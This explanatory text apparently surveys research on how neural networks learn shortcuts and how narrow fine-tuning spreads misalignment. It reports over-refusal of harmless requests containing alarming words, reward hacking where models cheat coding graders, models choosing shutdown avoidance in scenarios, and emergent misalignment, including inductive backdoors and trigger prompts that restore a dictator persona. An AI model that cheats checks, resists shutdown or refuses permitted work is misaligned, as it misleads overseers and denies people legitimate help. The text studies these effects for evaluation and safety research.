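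## When is the simplest rule that passes the tests an unsafe one?

The simplest rule that passes the tests is unsafe when it relies on a clue that appeared with the right response in training and in the tests, but doesn't always appear with it in use. Researchers have created this situation deliberately by building training data that two rules fit equally well, then testing the network on inputs where the rules give different answers to see which one it learned. Language models show a partial version of the same problem in how they refuse requests.

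### Networks that ignored all but the easiest clue

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses purpose-built artificial data to measure how strongly networks prefer a simple clue to complex ones that predict the answer just as well.

Each example belonged to one of two classes and had 50 numerical features, any one of which was enough to determine the class. For the first feature, a single cut at zero separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a rule needed four cuts. A rule with fewer cuts counted as simpler.

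To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them across the test examples, which removed their connection with the class. Scrambling the first feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling the other 49 changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. Networks also relied on one simple feature instead of 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the simple feature used the complex ones to classify every example correctly, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

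The same thing happened with pictures. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. If the intended rule was to recognize the vehicle, these networks would have scored perfectly on any test with the same pairings, but pictures of a truck with a 0 would have exposed the shortcut.

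Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to a simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and combined it with complex features that each predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right, when 100% was possible. If the compression account of Marty and colleagues is correct, networks would use the accurate features given enough data, but this training set was already large enough for networks to learn those features in isolation.

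A likely reason, as explained earlier, is that patterns learned first can leave few errors for further training to correct. Averaging the outputs of several networks did not solve the problem, because each had learned the same shortcut.

Later work has refined the finding and found a partial way around it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial data, where it is easy to say what counts as a feature. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reproduced the result with digits and vehicles, and found that Muon, a newer training method, did not change it.

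Yunis then trained a small network in many rounds, each time blocking the directions in the weights that had mattered most in earlier rounds. Eventually the network had to use the photographs. Swapping cars and trucks made almost no difference in the early rounds but caused errors on more than 60% of images in the late ones. Overall accuracy fell because the vehicles are harder to recognize. In larger image networks, the method was barely better than retraining from different random weights (30.4% against 29.8% accuracy on an unfamiliar task).

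### An agent that ran past the coin

Rules for acting can go wrong in the same way as rules for classifying. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) receives rewards for some outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The agent always started at the left of the level, and during training the coin was always at the right end.

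The trained agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. With the coin in random places, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right, with no information about the coin, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters rather than any tendency to aim for the coin.

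The agent was supposed to learn to get the coin, but it learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal can be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent guidance. "Right" is the same direction on every screen, whereas the coin is a small object the agent has to find. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the complexity of the two rules for this network.

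Any level with the coin in the middle could have distinguished the rules. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem, and the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that even spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in it.

The failure would be much less noticeable if only 2% of test levels had randomly placed coins. Going by the figures from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent that goes right would miss the coin in about 41% of those levels, or about 0.8% of all tests. If it succeeded in every other level, it would pass more than 99% of the tests, and an evaluator who looked only at the overall score would see an almost perfect agent.

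The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. The mouse kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the mouse learned to go to the cheese rather than the dish when the two were apart in about 1% of the training mazes.

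### Refusals triggered by alarming words

Refusing requests that contain alarming words (rule C in the earlier example) is a simple substitute for refusing harmful ones. Researchers test for this by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), an early collection of such questions, has 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe requests, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe requests. One version of Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon and replied that the question was not meaningful. *XSTest* attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words.

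The general name for this mistake is over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines it as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible, and gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Newer models' refusals can still depend on a single word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight recent models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. They also added a single alarming word to harmless requests that one model almost never refused, which raised refusals by 37 points more than adding a neutral word did.

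*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) deliberately produced such a dependence. The researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests containing words such as "drug", "kill" and "steal". The training responses included an explicit refusal when the request contained one chosen word, and otherwise only gave reasons not to help. The models then answered fewer harmless requests containing the chosen word, while their answers to other requests hardly changed.

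But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words independently and found that refusal depended mostly on actual harm and secondarily on the words. The model still refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words, compared with 8% of those without. So it seems to have learned a mixture of the intended rule and the shortcut.

The shortcut is easy to learn because alarming words are simple to detect and usually accompany harm in training data. Judging harm can require working out who is asking and why, since a shop owner and a thief may use the same words. Testers can distinguish the two rules with the requests described earlier, which are harmless ones that contain alarming words and harmful ones that don't. Refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon is mostly a nuisance, but it shows that the model's behavior depends on a cue other than harm.

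### Safety training that changes only the first few words

Refusals can also be superficial when safety training mainly changes how a response begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with versions that had only been pretrained. They measured how much the two versions' word predictions differed at each point in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

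Changing the opening was enough because pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal continues. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal to the Llama 2 model without safety training, its rate of harmful responses dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Safety training could therefore produce good test results by changing only how answers begin, a much smaller change than altering everything the model might write.

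Nothing in the training pushed the models to learn more than this. Example answers written for safety training don't normally start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. Later training rewards or penalizes the model's own answers, but a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful continuation to penalize.

The models were meant to learn to avoid harmful help at every point in an answer, but they learned to start with a refusal. Both rules produce the same answers on ordinary tests, so distinguishing them requires checking whether the model recovers when an answer has started with harmful help.

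To fix this, Qi and colleagues propose training on examples of such a recovery. Safety training then also influenced later parts of the answer, and the models often resisted common attacks better. Others have since achieved deeper effects with different methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text across the whole answer about three times as strongly as a standard method did.

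### Can varied tests find the shortcut?

One reply to these cases is that evaluators should vary their tests more. Each shortcut was easy to expose once someone had thought of the right test, so a varied enough set of tests might catch them all.

But someone has to think of the cue before they can vary it. The CoinRun agent trained on levels with many different layouts, which did not help because the coin was always in the same place. Varying the coin's position would have helped, but the position looked irrelevant to anyone who assumed that the agent was learning to pursue the coin.

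Exposing a shortcut may still leave several explanations of what the model learned. In CoinRun, the coin had always been next to a wall during training, so an agent that ran to the end of the level might have been heading for the wall or just going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times, which supports the explanation that it was going right. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both color and shape fit the training data, so the preference for color came from the network's bias.

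Software can do some of the searching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program to find mazes in which the mouse earned much less reward than it could have, then trained the mouse more on those. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, this method worked and ordinary training failed. The most advanced version, which could also edit mazes and knew the highest possible reward in each one, worked when only one maze in 100,000 separated the two goals.

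However, if no maze separated the goals, the search could find a difference between them only if the program's edits could move the cheese away from the corner. Whoever decides what the program may edit therefore still decides which cues it can discover. The method also needs a correct reward in every unusual case it finds. That reward is easy to assign when the goal is cheese, but for a language model, someone has to judge whether each strange response is safe.

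### Training networks to disagree

Researchers can avoid having to guess the cues by training several networks on the same data and pushing them to fit it in different ways. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly each network's output responded to small changes in each part of its input. During training, they penalized any two networks for responding to the same parts, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

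They tested it on images made of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a vehicle. Each picture alone indicated the right label. Without the penalty, all 32 networks relied on the handwritten digit, even though they had started from different random weights. With the penalty, some networks used the house number, some the clothing and some the object. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each set when only one picture was informative. Guessing would give 50%.

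| Informative picture | 32 ordinary networks | 32 networks trained to differ | Network trained on that picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Object | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Agreement among retrained copies of a model is weak evidence that the model learned the intended rule. All 32 ordinary networks agreed, but they were all wrong if the label was supposed to describe the clothing.

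The method finds alternative rules but doesn't identify the right one. Teney and colleagues stress that this requires information from outside the training data, such as a few examples from new conditions or an expert's knowledge of the task. The method also doesn't guarantee that a set will include the intended rule. On photographs of people doing various activities, where the background was an easy clue to use, the best of 64 networks raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 67.1%.

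A person can sometimes supply the missing information with little effort. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's algorithm to infer two possible goals from the CoinRun training data and unrewarded exploration of new levels. These matched going right and getting the coin. The algorithm could then show one picture typical of each goal to a person, who only had to choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got 71.70% of the randomly placed coins, up from 59.13%.

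Safety evaluators could use disagreement in a similar way. They could train several versions of a model to behave equally well on the existing tests but differently elsewhere, then look for requests on which the versions disagree. Those requests would make good new tests for the model that people will use. It isn't clear that this would work at the necessary scale. Yunis tried four ways of making language models learn different features from the same text, and none did better than training several models from different random starting weights.

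### When the safe rule takes more bits than its proxy

Shortcuts become a greater risk as the intended rule gets longer, because more rules are shorter than it. Teney and colleagues make this point about complex tasks in general. If a safe rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, there are almost 2^1000 shorter bit strings, and some of them describe rules that a simplicity bias would favor over the safe one.

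Most of those rules are easy to eliminate. When each test has two possible outcomes, a rule unrelated to safety gives the right response about half the time, so its chance of passing 1,020 independent tests is 2^−1020. Even with 2^1000 such rules, the expected number that pass is about one millionth.

Proxies can pass the tests because they are related to the safe rule. A proxy that gives the right response in 99.9% of tests has a 36% chance of passing all 1,020, and one whose cue is present in every test will pass any number of them. When a proxy and the safe rule both pass, the simplicity bias favors whichever is shorter, as in the earlier example of three rules that pass the same tests.

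Safe behavior could easily take longer to describe than a proxy for it, because the right response can depend on who is asking and why, as with the question about shoplifting, while a proxy can depend on the topic alone. Teney and colleagues point out that treating every simple rule as suspect suits some tasks and not others.

Pretraining may make the safe rule much shorter for a language model than it would be if written out in full. This fits the finding that refusals depend more on actual harm than on alarming words. It is less clear whether pretraining helps as much with behavior that human writing rarely describes, such as how an AI agent should use its access to a company's computers during a long task.

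## Why does narrow training change a language model's behavior broadly?

The leading explanation is that a language model learns many personas in pretraining, so switching personas can be a smaller change than learning a rule with an exception. A persona is a consistent pattern of behavior that a short description captures, such as "helpful" or "reckless". Pretraining text includes the words of doctors, swindlers, comedians and fictional villains, and to predict that text well, the model must be able to continue each of them convincingly. Later training makes one persona, the helpful assistant, the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this account in *The persona selection model* (2026).

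An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model can represent a million personas and a million subjects, so that specifying one persona or one subject takes about 20 bits. The model is then trained further on reckless advice about car repair. The change "be reckless" takes 20 bits, while "be reckless about car repair and stay helpful otherwise" takes at least 40, because it also has to specify the subject. Both changes fit the new data perfectly. If each extra bit halves a change's probability, the broad change is about a million times as likely as the narrow one, even though the data covered only car repair.

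### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example by accident in 2025 and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by briefly training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer had a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

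Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because its models learned to write the same flawed code. A helpful assistant would give a teacher flawed examples on request but would not slip flaws into a stranger's program, so this control and the original insecure-code dataset fit different personas.

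That control can still produce some misalignment, however. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and found almost no misalignment on the usual test questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

The original finding has held up in other models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code, and alignment scores fell in all four.

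Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, while the matching datasets of correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, a model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues, in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

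Narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned even when there is no safety training for it to wear away. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It showed little misalignment at first, but training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same training.

Researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a score. A score carries far less information than an example answer would, so the model could not have copied a villainous tone from the training text. This suggests that the persona was already available and that training only had to select it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the models' written reasoning.

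Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Turning up a single feature caused misalignment rates of up to 62%.

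### Harmless facts that add up to a character

Narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about personal matters, such as a favorite composer. Each answer was harmless on its own, but together they matched the biography of a notorious dictator. The questions shared an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked questions in that format, the model tended to take on the dictator's character and became broadly misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data and found that, when asked their own name in that format, the models gave the dictator's in 31% of answers. They also found that 11% of answers to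 the usual test questions were misaligned.

This is less surprising when we compare description lengths. If storing each answer separately took ten bits, storing all 90 would take 900. Picking out one of a million personas takes only about 20 bits, and it supplies all the answers along with everything else the model has learned about that person. No single example is harmful, so a developer who checked them one at a time for harmful content would find nothing to remove.

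### Can ordinary training find the narrow solution?

If a broad change and a narrow one fit the data equally well, some way of training might lead to the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a method by varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice many times, using 29 schedules according to the paper's workshop abstract. If a schedule had led to the narrow change, the resulting model would have fitted the financial advice at least as well as the others and scored clearly better on other subjects.

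On sets of 200 or more questions, no run with lower training loss beat a run with higher loss by more than about 4 points out of 100, and on the largest set of harmful questions the greatest such gap was about 2 points. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. This fits a strong bias toward the broad change, but the experiment used only one model and one dataset, and it varied the training schedule without changing what training rewards.

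A different approach does find narrow solutions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a behavior stays in the context where a model learned it. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users, or cheating on coding tasks. Each of the 120 training runs produced a separate model and used one of 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message.

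Before training, one study measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with having no system prompt. It took the activity without a prompt to represent the model's default persona. After training, it measured how narrowly each behavior had stayed in its context by subtracting the behavior's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Behaviors learned under prompts that moved the model further from its default persona tended to stay narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

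Zhao and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a shared default persona influences the model under every prompt. Training the model under a prompt where it acts much like this default would change the shared persona, so the new behavior would spread, while training it under a prompt where it acts very differently would have a more local effect. To test whether closeness to the default causes the spread, they first trained a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. When the model then learned to cheat under the mentor prompt, it cheated just as often under other prompts. Without the first step, it cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under the mentor prompt than under others.

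They also added a training penalty that grew as the model's answers without a system prompt moved away from the original model's. Without the penalty, Qwen trained to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 61% and 4.5%. The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that could be fooled. Ordinary training led to cheating on 42–55% of problems, depending on the prompt. The penalty reduced this to at most 0.2% while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

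The network can represent the narrow solution and learn it just as thoroughly, but ordinary training has an inductive bias toward the broad one.

### How much of this is simplicity?

Some measurements support the claim that the broad change is simpler. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by altering a single matrix of weights in the most restricted way possible, a change that two lists of numbers describe completely. A broad change in behavior can therefore have a very short description, given the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues that compared broad and narrow solutions directly and found the broad one much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability.

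But efficiency and stability are not description lengths. Zhao and colleagues measured how similar two contexts are, which is not a description length either. The test described earlier, which measures how small a change each rule requires, would be fairer. Until someone runs it for a range of broad and narrow behaviors, the arithmetic about 20 and 40 bits is an interpretation of the results.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that personas explain much, and propose that misalignment spreads to inputs that resemble the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answers to it became after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of models and datasets.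 When they instead told the original models to act evil, the models gave many harmful answers, but harm had no consistent relationship with distance (an average correlation of −0.08), unlike after fine-tuning.

The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed its form, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This suggests that the character implied by the data is not the only factor. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in later scores, so some questions are more susceptible to misalignment than others even before fine-tuning begins.

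The resulting behavior also varies more than a single character would suggest. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and discrimination. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect their fine-tuning method reached too little of the Qwen model to have much effect. Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates on the eight questions researchers usually ask, but in 68% of those pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior.

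The usual questions can miss a change entirely. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but their discrimination rose by an average of 0.18. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is brittle and may partly reflect surface features of the data.

Personas and distance are not strict rivals, since a model could learn a new persona most firmly for inputs like those it trained on. The persona account better explains why a legitimate reason for the flawed code made such a difference, and the distance account better explains why the damage is uneven. For an evaluator, the unevenness means that a good result on a few questions about character says little about a particular kind of misbehavior. (Whether anyone can calculate a failure rate in one domain from the rate in another is the subject of the next section.)

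### Good behavior spreads too

If narrow training can select a bad persona, it should also be able to select a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing, but with ordinary data in place of the health conversations.

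The model trained on health did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and significantly worse on one. The gains extended well beyond health. For example, on programming tasks that the model could "solve" only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The researchers tested more mundane explanations for the improvement in a model trained on good behavior in many domains. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, the improvement disappeared, so it came from what they rewarded, not from the topics. Greater caution explained part of the result, since refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But when they compared only the questions both models answered, the model trained on good behavior still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

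It also deteriorated less when they later fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment dropped by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. That comparison doesn't show whether the good behavior made the difference or whether long reinforcement learning of any kind would have had the same effect.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Goodman's notion of projection to ask which kind of good persona generalizes best beyond its training examples. They took a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests and fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The safe answers followed one of four outlooks: judging actions by their consequences,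 following moral duties, cultivating virtues, or deferring to humans. Even the least successful copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often across all categories.

The model trained on virtues was the safest when the safety examples covered all categories, but the model trained on consequences was the safest when they covered only harassment. A developer who chose an outlook by its results on familiar categories could therefore pick one that generalizes less well to new ones. The models also tended to agree with statements typical of their own outlook, although none of the safety examples asked about ethical theories. This suggests that they had learned more than a general habit of refusing.

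Models also have to learn good personas from their training text, and human writing rarely describes some of the behavior that developers want from AI agents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, show that developers can supply such writing. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the documents about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned but useful to an AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

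| Documents about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the internet | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The results for scenarios without matching documents matter most here, because the model had to apply what it had read to new situations. The effect of the good examples carried over fully to these scenarios, while the effect of the bad ones didn't carry over at all. When all the models had gone through the same later training and received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary internet text. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and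 picking the right action from two is easier than taking it unprompted during a long task.

### Keeping bad examples away from the default persona

Developers cannot always find and remove every bad example from the training data. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the damage from those that remain. During training, the developer adds an instruction that calls for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the bad answers, training should change the model's default persona less.

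In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way very rarely showed the bad trait by default. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that the instructions that most strongly brought out the bad behavior before training worked best, so developers can choose an instruction without training a model with each candidate.

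The bad behavior can still be triggered. Tan and colleagues brought it back with simple instructions such as "You write insecure code". Dubiński and colleagues used "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. They also inoculated models against the dictator's character with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never gave the dictator's name without an instruction, but they gave it almost every time when the training instruction was restored, and still at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

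Training a model on answers it wrote itself helps somewhat. In one comparison, this cut misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. In the reinforcement learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, inoculation left cheating at 23–45%, while their penalty left almost none.

### Does the spread make tests more trustworthy?

The tendency of narrow training to change behavior broadly could help an evaluator. A model that learned a persona should behave in much the same way across many situations, so it would not have to be tested in every one, as a model with a separate rule for each would. Good behavior in the tests would then be evidence of a good persona, which the evaluator could use to predict behavior in untested situations. The results on health training and pretraining documents are the best support for this hope.

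The same tendency could also let a small unsafe part of the training data determine the whole persona. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, misalignment appeared only once about a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. But the feature linked to morally questionable characters was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad and tests still detected no misalignment. Wang and colleagues also nearly eliminated the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* found that such fast recovery partly reflected surface features of the data, and that models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

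Training on a mixture of good and bad data can leave an evaluator worse off than training on bad data alone, which produces a bad persona everywhere. In the car repair example, the short change "be reckless" fits the data only because the data covers no other subject. If the data also includes good answers about cooking and law, that change no longer fits, and the simplest one that does may be to be reckless about cars and helpful otherwise.

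Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked it to answer the same questions inside a Python template, which resembled the insecure training data, 22.3% were misaligned. The helpful data had made the model look safe on ordinary tests by teaching it to behave well in contexts unlike the insecure code.

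Training on good data afterward reduced the problem much further but did not remove it. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python template, about ten times its rate on the ordinary questions. An evaluator who knows what a model was trained on can look for such exceptions by writing test questions that resemble the worst parts of the training data, even if their subjects are unrelated.

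## Can the failure rate in an untested domain be computed from a tested one?

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the failure rate in an untested domain, but only if researchers have already tested similar models in both domains, and the estimate is too rough to show that failures are rare. The method relies on a pattern found in image classifiers. When researchers tested many of them on two kinds of input and plotted one score against the other, the points often fell close to a line. An evaluator can then use that line to estimate a new model's score on the second kind of input from its score on the first. This is the most direct alternative to assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones, because it uses measured results and doesn't require knowing which function the model computes.

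### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines using more than 3,000 models. They tested 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, on other photographs from that set and on CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had assembled in almost the same way. The models made more mistakes on CIFAR-10.2, but the increase was predictable because a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly (R² of 0.997). A line also fitted well when the new images were satellite pictures from later years (R² of 0.984). Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line.

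The lines are straightest after a probit transform, which converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve. The position is the point with that percentage of the curve's area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Percentages under 50% become negative, with 10% at −1.28 and 0.1% at −3.09. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, where a change from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors.

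A simple case shows why the probit scale works. Suppose a classifier gives each image a score, and the scores for each class form a bell curve. Its accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate the center of the curve from the cutoff between the classes. That number is the probit of the accuracy. If new images are less distinctive, the distance might shrink to 0.7 of its old value for every classifier. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy would then go from 2 standard deviations to 1.4, which corresponds to 92% accuracy. One with 84% accuracy would go from 1 to 0.7, which corresponds to 76%. On the probit scale, both classifiers lie on a line with a slope of 0.7.

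Miller and colleagues prove that this still holds approximately if the new images also differ from the old ones in a random direction, because a random direction hardly affects any given classifier when the data has many dimensions. The proof doesn't work if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. People who search for inputs that make a model fail are doing something similar, so an evaluator can't use a line fitted to ordinary inputs to predict the results of deliberate attacks.

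### When the line breaks

For some changes of domain, accuracy in the new domain has no linear relation to accuracy in the tested one. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, used to train and test models that detect tumors. Models that were 95% accurate on images like those in training had learned different rules, and their accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

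Accuracy in the two domains can even move in opposite directions, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning data like the training data and data unlike it.) They retrained only the last layer of networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, the versions that did better at the hospitals in the training data did slightly worse at the new one.

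The pattern became obvious when Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time, with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. Up to a point, versions that did better at the familiar hospitals also did better at the new one, but past that point, further gains at the familiar hospitals came with worse results at the new one. They found trade-offs in four of five other datasets too.

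They attribute the trade-off to shortcuts, such as an image's background, that help in one domain and mislead in the other. The more a model relies on them, the better it does in tests and the worse it does in use. Earlier studies could miss this because they mostly compared models with high scores on familiar data. A developer who always releases the version with the best test results could miss it for the same reason.

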